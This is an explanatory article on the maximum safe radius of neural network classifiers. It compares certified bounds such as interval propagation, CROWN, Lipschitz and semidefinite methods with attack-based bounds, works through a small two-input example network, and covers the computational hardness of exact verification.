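# How certified, probabilistic and empirical methods trade rigour, scale and tightness in measuring a neural network's maximum safe radius

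## What is the maximum safe radius, and what can be known about it?

The maximum safe radius of an input is the distance from it to the nearest input that a neural network puts in another class. It measures how far the input can be disturbed in any direction without changing the network's decision. This matters most where a wrong decision does harm. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) name autonomous vehicles and assistants for reading medical images as systems that already rely on neural networks.

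For a network of practical size, the exact radius is usually impractical to compute. Proofs give a lower bound on it, and searches for misclassified inputs give an upper bound. Statistical methods give results that hold with a stated confidence, or that cover all but a few disturbances.

### Classifiers, margins and distances

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, computes a score for every class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A neural network does this in layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to every sum. The most common such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with a kink wherever one of its ReLUs switches on or off.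 Most of the difficulty in measuring the radius comes from the number of linear pieces.

The margin at an input is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. With scores of 7, 5 and 1, the margin is 2. As the input changes, the prediction stays the same until the margin of the originally predicted class falls below zero.

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the network classifies differently from the original. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) describes a network trained on German traffic signs whose classification went from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" when one pixel was changed.

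Two distances are standard for measuring how much an input has changed. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can differ greatly. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, while shifting only one pixel by 0.5 makes both distances 0.5. A radius therefore means little unless the reader knows which distance was used. Wu suggests that ℓ∞ suits a change in lighting, which moves all pixels by about the same amount, and that a count of altered pixels suits an object blocking part of the lens. Neither faithfully measures what a person would notice, and Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017),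 in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, call the choice of distance a difficult question and adopt the usual kind for the sake of comparison.

### The definition

Let x be the input and let m(x′) be the margin, at some other input x′, of the class that the network predicts at x. The maximum safe radius is then

R(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : m(x′) < 0 },

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the chosen distance and "inf" (infimum) stands for the largest number that none of these distances falls below.

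The term comes from work on formal verification. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define the maximum safe radius as the minimum distance from the original input to an adversarial example. They consider only valid inputs, whose values all lie between 0 and 1, and search only within a preset distance d. If there is no adversarial example within d, they set the radius to slightly more than d. They also define the radius for one chosen wrong class at a time, a restriction that Wu's thesis drops. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, use an infimum instead of a minimum. This matters only at the decision boundary, where two classes tie, because adversarial examples can come arbitrarily close to the boundary without lying on it.

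The maximum safe radius has several other names in the literature. Elsaleh and colleagues call it the "local robustness radius". Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) call it the "minimum adversarial distortion" in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, and *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) uses the term "robust radius". Brau and colleagues call it the distance to the decision boundary.

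### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes, A and B. Its hidden layer has two ReLUs, one fed with x1 + x2 and the other with x1 − x2. Class A always scores 1, and class B scores the sum of the two ReLUs. The margin of class A is therefore

m(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

At the input (0, 0) both ReLUs give zero, so the margin is 1 and the network predicts A.

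For the ℓ∞ radius, consider the box in which x1 and x2 each lie between −r and r, and ask how large the two ReLU terms can become together. There are four cases:

- Both ReLUs are on. Then x2 cancels and the terms add up to 2·x1, which is at most 2r.
- Only the first is on. The total is x1 + x2, again at most 2r.
- Only the second is on. The total is x1 − x2, at most 2r.
- Both are off, and the total is zero.

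The smallest margin in the box is thus 1 − 2r. It reaches zero at r = 1/2 and is negative for any larger box, so the ℓ∞ radius at (0, 0) is exactly 1/2. Each ReLU can reach 2r, the first at the corner (r, r) and the second at (r, −r), but they never do so at the same point.

The ℓ2 radius is also 1/2. A disc of radius 1/2 fits inside the box of half-width 1/2, so the whole disc is safe. No larger disc is safe, because the point (1/2, 0) on the rim has margin zero and any point just to the right of it has a negative margin. The two radii happen to be equal for this network, but in general the ℓ2 radius is at least as large as the ℓ∞ radius and often much larger.

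The sections below try each approach on this network, where its answer can stand beside the true value.

### Why the two bounds are so unequal

The distance from an image to any adversarial example is an attack radius, an upper bound on the image's maximum safe radius. A single adversarial example at distance 0.3 therefore proves that the maximum safe radius is at most 0.3. Anyone can check the proof by running the network once, however the example was found.

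The claim that the radius is at least 0.3 covers every input within that distance, and even a tiny region contains too many inputs to try one by one. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can change by at most one grey level out of 256, each has at least two permitted values, so there are at least 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. A failed search for an adversarial example doesn't prove the claim either, since a better search may find one. Brau and colleagues describe many defences that seemed to make networks robust but failed once attacks improved.

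A proof must cover every input in the region. The usual method is to find the smallest margin in the region. If it is positive, no input there can change the class. Finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation, so many methods compute a lower bound on it instead. A positive bound is also enough for a proof. If the bound is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the region may contain an adversarial example or the bound may be too pessimistic. A radius for which such a proof succeeds is called a certified radius, and it is a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. According to *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), most sound verifiers can provide only a lower bound on the maximum safe radius.

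### From yes or no to a radius

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius r. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible results: the verifier proves the region safe, finds a counterexample, or reaches no conclusion. A sound verifier never reports an unsafe region as safe. A complete verifier, given enough time, always reaches one of the two definite results. The guarantee depends only on soundness, since an incomplete verifier that is sound can fail to reach a conclusion but cannot wrongly report a region as safe. In practice the line between complete and incomplete verifiers is less sharp because, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some questions open. Raising the limit can resolve more of them.

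Binary search turns a verifier's answers into a radius. Carlini and colleagues start with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit equal to the distance of an adversarial example found by an ordinary attack. They then run a sound and complete verifier at the radius halfway between the two. A proof of safety raises the lower limit to that radius, a counterexample reduces the upper limit, and the search repeats until the limits are within 0.001 of each other. Starting from a good attack saves time because the search needs fewer calls to the verifier, and each call is slow.

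Suppose an attack on the two-input network has found the point (0.9, 0), where the margin is −0.8. The maximum safe radius then lies between 0 and 0.9. The verifier proves that a radius of 0.45 is safe, because the smallest margin in that box is 0.1. It then finds counterexamples at radii of 0.675, 0.5625 and 0.50625. After these four queries, the maximum safe radius lies between 0.45 and 0.50625, and after ten the gap is below 0.001.

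On real networks, some queries do not finish in time. Elsaleh and colleagues ran such a search on 1,000 MNIST images with a small fully connected network, at a precision of 0.001. The standard search found the radius for 160 images within the time limit, while a version that reuses dead ends recorded in earlier queries found it for 185.

The search also works with an incomplete verifier, but it finds the largest radius the verifier can prove safe, which may be smaller than the maximum safe radius. If the verifier reaches no conclusion at some radius, the search tries a smaller one, but this does not lower the upper bound on the maximum safe radius. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) therefore runs separate searches. One repeats an attack at larger or smaller radii to find the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. The others use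 incomplete verifiers in the same way to find the largest radius each can prove safe. The maximum safe radius lies between these results, and running the searches for longer will not close the gap.

### A radius for each input, or one score for the network

Many papers fix one radius in advance and report accuracy at that radius, instead of reporting a radius for each input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a method has proved safe at that radius. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that survive a given set of attacks. Both measures require correct classification because a proof of safety shows only that the network's answer is stable. Brau and colleagues remark that a network may be confidently wrong at an input and certified to stay wrong all around it.

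The true robust accuracy lies between the two scores. Sometimes they meet. Tjeng and colleagues took an MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, found adversarial examples for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved all the others safe, so its robust accuracy at that radius is exactly 95.62 per cent. More often a gap remains, and its size depends on the verifier as well as on the network. In an MNIST experiment by Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, an expensive verifier certified 22 per cent of the inputs. Running a cheap verifier first, and the expensive one only on what was left, raised the figure to 36 per cent, partly because the expensive method had failed to converge on some inputs. The upper bound stood at 48 per cent. The network was the same throughout, so a low certified accuracy may reflect a fragile network or merely a weak proof.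 (Readers of that paper should know that it uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the certified share.)

Scoring a network at one fixed radius takes one query per input, while finding each input's radius by binary search takes several. But the score discards information, since a network whose radius is 0.09 at every test input and one whose radius is 0.001 at every test input both score zero at 0.1. An average radius can also mislead, because a few very stable inputs can raise it while many others remain fragile. Wu therefore treats the mean over a dataset as an empirical indication, not a guarantee about the dataset as a whole. If the radius of each input is known, one can compute both the average and the score at any radius.

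### Rigour, scale and tightness

The usefulness of a method's result depends on the method's rigour, scale and tightness. Rigour is the strength of the method's claim. Scale is the size of network and input it can handle in a given time. Tightness is how close its bound is to the maximum safe radius.

Rigour comes in four grades.

| Strength of claim | What the method asserts at radius r | What follows for the maximum safe radius |
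|---|---|---|
| Proof | No input within r changes the class | It is at least r |
| Proof at a stated confidence | No input within r changes the class, unless the method's own random draws were unlucky, which has a small stated probability | It is at least r, at that confidence |
| Statement about most perturbations | A perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution rarely changes the class | No lower bound: a rare adversarial example may lie very close |
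| A search found nothing | Certain attacks failed within r | No lower bound |

Randomised smoothing is the main example of a proof at a stated confidence. Its radius belongs to a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the original network gives most often under random noise. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) likewise separates the deterministic certificates of verifiers from the probabilistic certificate of smoothing. Wu's thesis instead sorts verification methods into exact answers, one-sided bounds, bounds that converge from both sides, and statistical guarantees. All but the statistical guarantees are proofs in the table's sense, and those proofs differ in tightness.

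The size of the network or the size of the input can limit how well a method scales. Wu notes that methods which translate the network into a set of constraints slow down as the number of hidden neurons grows, while those which search through changes to the input slow down as the number of input values grows. An MNIST image has 784 input values, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common format for larger classifiers, has 150,528. A method may therefore work on a deep network with small images but fail on a shallow one with large images, or the reverse.

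Tightness is harder to observe than rigour or scale because the true radius is unknown for most networks. Researchers can still measure the gap between a certified radius and an attack radius for the same input, and neither can be off by more than that gap. Wu and colleagues bounded the ℓ2 radius of one MNIST image between 0.012 and 2.84, so at least one bound was far from the true radius, but the gap alone could not show which.

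## How much of the radius can be proved quickly?

Finding the exact minimum of the margin in a region can take hours. The methods in this section instead compute a lower bound on it, which takes far less time. They are sound but incomplete, and the radii they certify are sometimes several times smaller than the maximum safe radius.

Some methods enclose all of a layer's possible outputs in a simple shape and pass that shape on to the next layer. Others bound how steeply the margin can fall as the input moves away from its starting point.

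### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method that follows shapes through the network is interval bound propagation. It starts from the range of each input value and computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. Let a layer have inputs between α_j and β_j, weights W_ij and added constants b_i. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, gives limits for the i-th weighted sum that are equivalent to

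l_i = b_i + Σ_j min(W_ij α_j, W_ij β_j) and u_i = b_i + Σ_j max(W_ij α_j, W_ij β_j).

The lower limit uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight, and the upper limit does the reverse. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. In the last layer, Tang first subtracts the other class's weights from those of the predicted class, so that the final range bounds the margin directly. This is tighter than bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting them.

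In the example network, if the input lies in the box of half-width r around (0, 0), both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2r and 2r. Each ReLU then outputs a value between 0 and 2r, so the margin is at least 1 − 4r, which is positive when r is below 1/4. Interval bounds therefore certify a radius of 1/4, half the true value of 1/2.

Each of these ranges is as narrow as it can be, but adding them gives a loose bound because the two maxima occur at different values of x2. This can happen without a ReLU. The sum of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 is 2·x1, which lies between −2r and 2r, but adding their ranges gives −4r to 4r. In a deep network, every layer adds quantities that depend on the same inputs, and the excess grows from layer to layer.

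In return, the calculation takes only about as much computation as a few ordinary evaluations of the network, so it is feasible for any network that can be run.

### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

The excess shrinks if the method carries formulas rather than ranges through the network. If a verifier has shown that one neuron is at most x1 + x2 and another at most x1 − x2, it can add the two formulas, and x2 cancels. Weighted sums of linear formulas are linear, so only the ReLU causes difficulty.

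Let z be the input of a ReLU, a its output, and l and u the limits on z. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is always on and a = z. If u is at most zero, it is always off and a = 0. Neither case loses anything. When l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, and its graph has a kink inside the range. The smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

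The third inequality bounds the ReLU from above by the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The gap is largest at the kink, where it equals −ul/(u − l), so wider ranges give larger errors.

With every unstable ReLU replaced by its triangle, the smallest margin becomes the answer to a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Standard software solves these exactly, but slowly for a large network. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) avoid the software by keeping only one of the two lower edges, or a line between them, a ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1. They then work backwards from the output:

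1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a negative weight with its upper line, and each output that has a positive weight with its lower line. The result cannot exceed the margin.
3. Write the inputs of those ReLUs in terms of the layer before, collect terms, and repeat until only the network's input is left. This gives a linear function A·x′ + b that lies below the margin everywhere in the region.
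4. Compute the lowest value of that function in the region. For an ℓ∞ radius r around x it is A·x + b − r‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For an ℓ2 radius, the length of A takes the place of ‖A‖₁.

In the example network l = −2r and u = 2r for both ReLUs, and the upper line is a ≤ z/2 + r. Both ReLUs enter the margin with a negative sign, so step 2 uses the upper line twice:

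m ≥ 1 − (x1 + x2)/2 − r − (x1 − x2)/2 − r = 1 − 2r − x1.

The x2 terms cancel this time. The linear bound's lowest value in the box is 1 − 3r, so the certified radius is 1/3. At r = 0.3 the interval bound is −0.2, which is too low to certify that radius, while the linear bound is 0.1 and the true minimum is 0.4. The remaining error comes from the lines, which each give 1.5r at (r, 0), where each ReLU outputs r.

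The lower line doesn't affect the bound in this example, but it matters in most networks. Salman, Yang and colleagues explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that an older method, Fast-Lin, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the lower slope separately for each neuron, setting α to 1 when u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the lines small. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the adjustment can stop at any time.

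The lines depend on l and u for every hidden neuron, and a verifier can compute those limits quickly or more carefully. Tang describes the options as settings of a single algorithm. Without backward substitution, the algorithm is interval bound propagation. If intervals supply the limits for the hidden layers and only the output gets a backward pass, it is CROWN-IBP. If every neuron in every layer gets its own backward pass, it is CROWN or Fast-Lin, depending on the lower lines. In a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons, intervals take on the order of Ln² multiplications and full CROWN on the order of L²n³. With five layers of 1,000 neurons, full CROWN needs roughly 5,000 times as much arithmetic, although graphics processors handle it well because it consists of large matrix products.

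Solving the full linear programme for every neuron takes far more computation still. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 10,000 linear programmes per image. If each programme took ten seconds, one processor would need 11 days for ten images.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant of the margin is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the margin by more than L·d. If the margin at x is m(x), the input must therefore travel at least m(x)/L before the class can change:

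R(x) ≥ m(x)/L.

With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest such ratio over all the other classes, each with its own score difference and constant (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024, *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*). This is the only method here that needs no new analysis for each input. Once L is known, a certificate takes one evaluation of the network and a division.

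A good L is hard to find. The simplest method is to multiply the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can enlarge a change in its input. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so it contributes a factor of 1. For ℓ∞ distance, the norm of a weight matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. In the example network, the first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the output layer has the single row (−1, −1), so both norms are 2 and L = 4. The margin at (0, 0) is 1, so the certified radius is 1/4.

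The true Lipschitz constant is 2, half the product. On each linear piece of the margin, the slope with respect to ℓ∞ distance is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives, which is 2 wherever at least one ReLU is on. Using L = 2 would give a certified radius of 1/2, which is the exact maximum safe radius. The product is twice as large because the output layer's change is greatest when both hidden neurons change by the full amount together, which the first layer cannot make them do.

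A large ReLU network has too many linear pieces to inspect one by one, so its true Lipschitz constant usually can't be computed. Estimating it from sampled slopes is easy, but a sample can miss the steepest piece, so the result is not a proof. LipSDP computes a tighter upper bound on the constant than the product of norms, but takes much longer. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on small networks. For one convolutional MNIST network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, the product of norms took 0.1 seconds to compute and gave a certified accuracy of 77.5 per cent, while LipSDP took 0.9 hours and gave 78.5 per cent. The attack put the upper limit on certified accuracy at 84.5 per cent.

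Even a perfect Lipschitz constant describes the steepest slope anywhere, including places far from the input x. A margin that is nearly flat around x but steep elsewhere therefore gets the same constant as one that is just as steep everywhere. Entesari and colleagues reduce this problem with an "anchored" constant, which compares the value at x with values at all other points but ignores slopes between two other points. The function tanh, an S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, has an ordinary Lipschitz constant of 1 but an anchored constant below 0.582 at the point 2.

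They also use the slope at x itself. Let g be the size of the margin's gradient at x, measured in the norm that matches the chosen distance, and let K be a bound on how fast the gradient can change, called the curvature constant. At a distance d the margin is then at least m − g·d − K·d²/2. Setting this to zero gives a certified radius of

(−g + √(g² + 2Km)) / K.

Suppose the margin is 1, the gradient 0.5 and the curvature constant K is 1. The formula gives a radius of 1, while a Lipschitz constant of 2 would give 0.5. The curvature bound gives the larger radius until K reaches 6. Like the Lipschitz constant, K is computed by combining bounds layer by layer, so it accumulates the same kind of excess. It also requires a smooth activation function such as tanh. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, so no finite K exists for the example network or for most of the networks in this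 literature.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 several groups had built verifiers that relax a network one layer at a time, each a little tighter than the last. Salman and colleagues found that all of these methods share one limit on the radius they can prove safe, and that on the networks they tested this limit lies well below the radius at which attacks succeed.

The methods were either primal or dual. Primal methods replace each activation function with a convex region, such as the triangle, and look for the smallest margin that these regions allow. Dual methods allow violations of the equations that link each layer's output to its input, but add a weighted penalty to the margin for each violation. For any choice of weights, the minimum of this sum is a valid lower bound on the margin, so the task is to find weights that make the bound as high as possible.

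The first theorem shows that, under mild conditions, the best dual bound for a relaxed problem equals the primal bound. The second shows that applying the dual approach to the exact ReLU equations does not avoid the loss from relaxation. For activation functions that act on each neuron separately, the best bound from the dual of the exact problem equals the best bound from the tightest layer-wise relaxation. This result covers ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, as well as max pooling over windows that do not overlap. For a ReLU network, the limit for both approaches is therefore the bound from the linear programme with a triangle for every unstable neuron.

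The barrier for the example network is at a radius of 1/3. The bounds of −2r and 2r on its hidden neurons are already exact, and the full linear programme gives the same bound as CROWN, 1 − 3r, which reaches zero at r = 1/3. Choosing different relaxation lines or dual variables therefore cannot bring a layer-wise method closer to 1/2.

To measure the barrier on real networks, Salman and colleagues had to solve the full linear programme with the tightest available limits for every neuron. They solved about 100 million linear programmes on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the result with a fast greedy method, which computes a dual bound in one backward pass, and with projected gradient descent, an attack that lowers the margin in many small steps. For each of the three methods, they used binary search to find an ℓ∞ radius.

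These are the mean radii for a small convolutional network on ten MNIST images:

| How the network was trained | Greedy bound | Full linear programme | Attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| To make proofs easier | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.227 |

The full linear programme raised the certified radius of the normally trained network by about a quarter, but the attack radius was still 2.8 times as large. Across all the MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the attack radii were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii. For MNIST networks trained to make proofs easier, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the paper gives a ratio of 1.5 to 2 for all networks. Its listed medians for the full linear programme range from about 1.3 to 2.1, and in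 these the networks trained for provability had no consistent advantage.

Ten images per dataset is a very small sample, and the attack radius is only an upper bound on the maximum safe radius. A factor of 3 could in principle mean that the proof was nearly perfect and the attack poor, but a second experiment makes that unlikely. On the MNIST test set at a radius of 0.1, the full linear programme certified 38.4 per cent of images for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on adversarial examples. An exact solver with an hour per image proved 65.6 per cent safe. At least 27 per cent of the images were therefore safe but impossible to certify with any layer-wise relaxation, and this figure does not depend on the quality of an attack. For a network of the same size trained for provability, the linear programme certified 82.8 per cent and the exact solver 85.6 per cent.

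Salman and colleagues note that the barrier matters less when the network can be trained so that loose bounds are good enough. For an existing network, they trace the looseness to three causes. The relaxation treats each neuron's range separately, so it ignores which combinations of values can occur in a layer. Loose limits in early layers widen the limits in later ones, and every unstable ReLU adds a little error.

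### Constraints on several neurons at once

A verifier can get past the barrier by constraining several neurons together. In the example network, the outputs a1 and a2 of the two ReLUs satisfy a1 + a2 ≤ 2r everywhere in the box. Adding this joint constraint gives a certified radius of exactly 1/2. No combination of constraints on a1 alone and a2 alone implies the joint constraint.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) work through a similar case in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. The larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1, and a network can compute it as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while a relaxation that links the ReLU's output to both hidden values gives exactly 1.

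They then proved that joint constraints cannot always give the exact answer, however many are used. Their counterexample has two hidden neurons whose outputs (u1, u2) can reach the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point (1, 1) halfway between them. Later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 over all reachable points and equals 1 at its smallest. But any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the value is 0, so a verifier that encloses each layer in a convex region cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

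Constraints that span several layers have the same problem. A relaxation that jointly treats any fixed fraction of a network's depth, short of the whole, has large errors on some networks. Mao and colleagues call this a universal convex barrier, and the proof assistant Lean has checked their proofs. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how large the errors are on a typical trained network, where joint constraints do improve the bounds.

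Computation limits the use of joint constraints in practice, because the number of possible groups of neurons grows quickly with the width of a layer, and so does the work of describing the region for each group. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore applies joint constraints only to a small set of neurons, chosen by a rule of thumb, and uses single-neuron bounds for the rest.

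Cutting planes are extra linear inequalities that hold for the real network but remove part of the relaxed region. The verifiers GCP-CROWN and BICCOS find them using a mixed-integer solver and combine them with branch and bound, which splits a region into cases according to which ReLUs are on. Much of their advantage over α-CROWN comes from this splitting. On a small fully connected MNIST network at an ℓ2 radius of 1, Chiu and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 1.5 per cent for α-CROWN, 36 per cent for splitting alone, and 38 and 41 per cent for the two verifiers that add cutting planes.

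### Why ℓ2 distance needs other tools

That figure of 1.5 per cent is low even for a fast method because the radius is measured in ℓ2 distance. CROWN and its relatives keep a separate range for each neuron, and together these ranges form a box, which suits ℓ∞ distance well. The ℓ2 region is a ball, and in n dimensions the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for 784 values.

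Semidefinite relaxations describe the ball much better. They rewrite the ReLU as the quadratic conditions a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0, and treat each product of two neuron values as a separate variable. The matrix of these variables must be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of real products is, and this requirement links all the neurons to one another. For n neurons, the matrix has n² entries and the running time grows roughly as n³. According to Chiu and colleagues, such methods are impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons.

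SDP-CROWN (2025) builds one piece of this machinery into CROWN. It keeps the slopes of CROWN's lines but recalculates the constant term for a ball instead of a box, which adds one parameter per layer. For a single ReLU layer centred on zero, this constant can provably be up to √n times tighter.

In the example network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each range from −√2·r to √2·r on a disc of radius r, and each ReLU's upper line is z/2 + r/√2. CROWN adds the two constants to get √2·r, so the margin is at least 1 − x1 − √2·r, which certifies a radius of 0.414. But the two hidden values cannot both be extreme, since the sum of their squares is at most 2r². SDP-CROWN instead takes the square root of the sum of the constants' squares, which is r. The bound becomes 1 − x1 − r, which certifies a radius of 1/2, the true value.

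| Method | ℓ∞ radius proved for the example network | ℓ2 radius proved |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.250 | 0.354 |
| Triangle relaxation, CROWN | 0.333 | 0.414 |
| Product of layer norms | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| SDP-CROWN | designed for ℓ2 | 0.500 |
| Maximum safe radius | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The product of layer norms is also exact here for ℓ2 distance. The first layer stretches every change by exactly √2 and the output layer by at most √2, and both layers stretch a step along x1 by √2. This crude method can beat far more elaborate ones on larger networks too. Chiu and colleagues compared the following certified accuracies on 200 images, with the average time per image. For the layer norms, the time listed is the total for computing the constant once.

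| Method | Small fully connected MNIST network, ℓ2 radius 1 | Large convolutional CIFAR-10 network, ℓ2 radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 2.5% (47 s) |
| Full linear programme | 9% (75 s) | too slow |
| Product of layer norms | 29% (0.02 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |
| GCP-CROWN | 41% (173 s) | 6% (286 s) |
| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53% (0.3 h) | too slow |
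| Images that survived the attack | 54% | 72.5% |

The full semidefinite relaxation nearly closes the gap on the small network but could not run on the large one, which has 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN ran on the large network, and its result was within nine percentage points of the attack's.

These results favour the Lipschitz bound, and to some extent SDP-CROWN, because Chiu and colleagues had retrained every network to have a small product of layer norms. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that had not been retrained this way. The bound based on the product of layer norms certified no images on any of them. α-CROWN certified at most 5 per cent, and SDP-CROWN between 9 and 42 per cent.

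SDP-CROWN does worse on such networks because of how it tracks the ball through the layers. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in another ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. If the tilted ellipsoid is long and thin, the enclosure is much too wide in the thin directions. The 2026 method keeps the tilted ellipsoid and adjusts the slopes of the lines as well as their constants. Handling the tilted ellipsoid exactly would bring back the full semidefinite problem, so the method replaces the matrix condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. The resulting bound is still valid but somewhat looser.

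On the same five networks, it certified between 37.5 and 90.5 per cent of images. The gain was largest for an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, where certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 rose from 33 to 90.5 per cent. The gap between the share of images certified and the share that survived the attack was wider for a CIFAR-10 network, also trained on adversarial examples, at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255. On that network, SDP-CROWN certified 9 per cent of images in an average of 8 seconds each, and the new method certified 39.5 per cent in 25 seconds. Adding branch and bound raised this to 49 per cent in 49 seconds, while 63.5 per cent of the images survived the attack.

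## What does it cost to find the exact radius?

Fast verifiers lose tightness because they replace every unstable ReLU with straight lines. An exact method instead considers each one both off and on. Two unstable ReLUs give four combinations and 30 give about a billion. Trained networks often have hundreds of unstable ReLUs, so exact methods are practical only when they can rule out most combinations without checking each one, which is not possible on every network.

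### Why the problem is hard

In complexity theory, an algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast algorithm can check a proof of every "yes". Whether a network has an adversarial example within radius r is such a question, since the adversarial example is itself the proof. The hardest questions in NP are called "NP-complete". A fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every question in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

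Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in 2017 that proving linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that the narrower question of whether an adversarial example exists is also NP-complete for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and related distances. Proving that a region is safe is therefore coNP-complete. Unless NP and coNP are equal, which few expect, some safe regions have no short proof.

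The argument turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause hold. The network is built as follows:

1. Each variable gets one input value. The starting point has every value at 1/2, so within an ℓ∞ radius of 1/2 each value can go anywhere from 0 to 1. A value above 1/2 stands for true, and any other value for false.
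2. Two ReLUs make a step function, (ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − μ))/μ, which is 0 when t is at most 0 and 1 when t is at least μ. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so μ can be small enough that t never falls in between.
3. Steps make logic. "Not" is 1 − t, "or" tests whether its inputs add up to at least 1, and "and" tests whether all of them are 1.
4. These parts together compute the formula. An extra check puts the starting point itself in class 0. Any other input is in class 1 if its truth values satisfy the formula, and in class 0 if they do not.

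An adversarial example exists exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies the formula. The network is not much larger than the formula, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The same construction rules out fast approximation in the worst case. If the formula has a solution, an adversarial example lies only μ from the starting point, because a value just above 1/2 already counts as true; otherwise, no adversarial example exists at any distance. An algorithm that estimated every radius to within a factor of 1,000 could tell these cases apart and so solve 3-SAT. Weng, Zhang and colleagues had published a related result in 2018 for ℓ1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. They showed that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true radius, where n is the number of neurons. Methods such as CROWN do not contradict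 this, because they don't guarantee how close their lower bounds are to the true radius.

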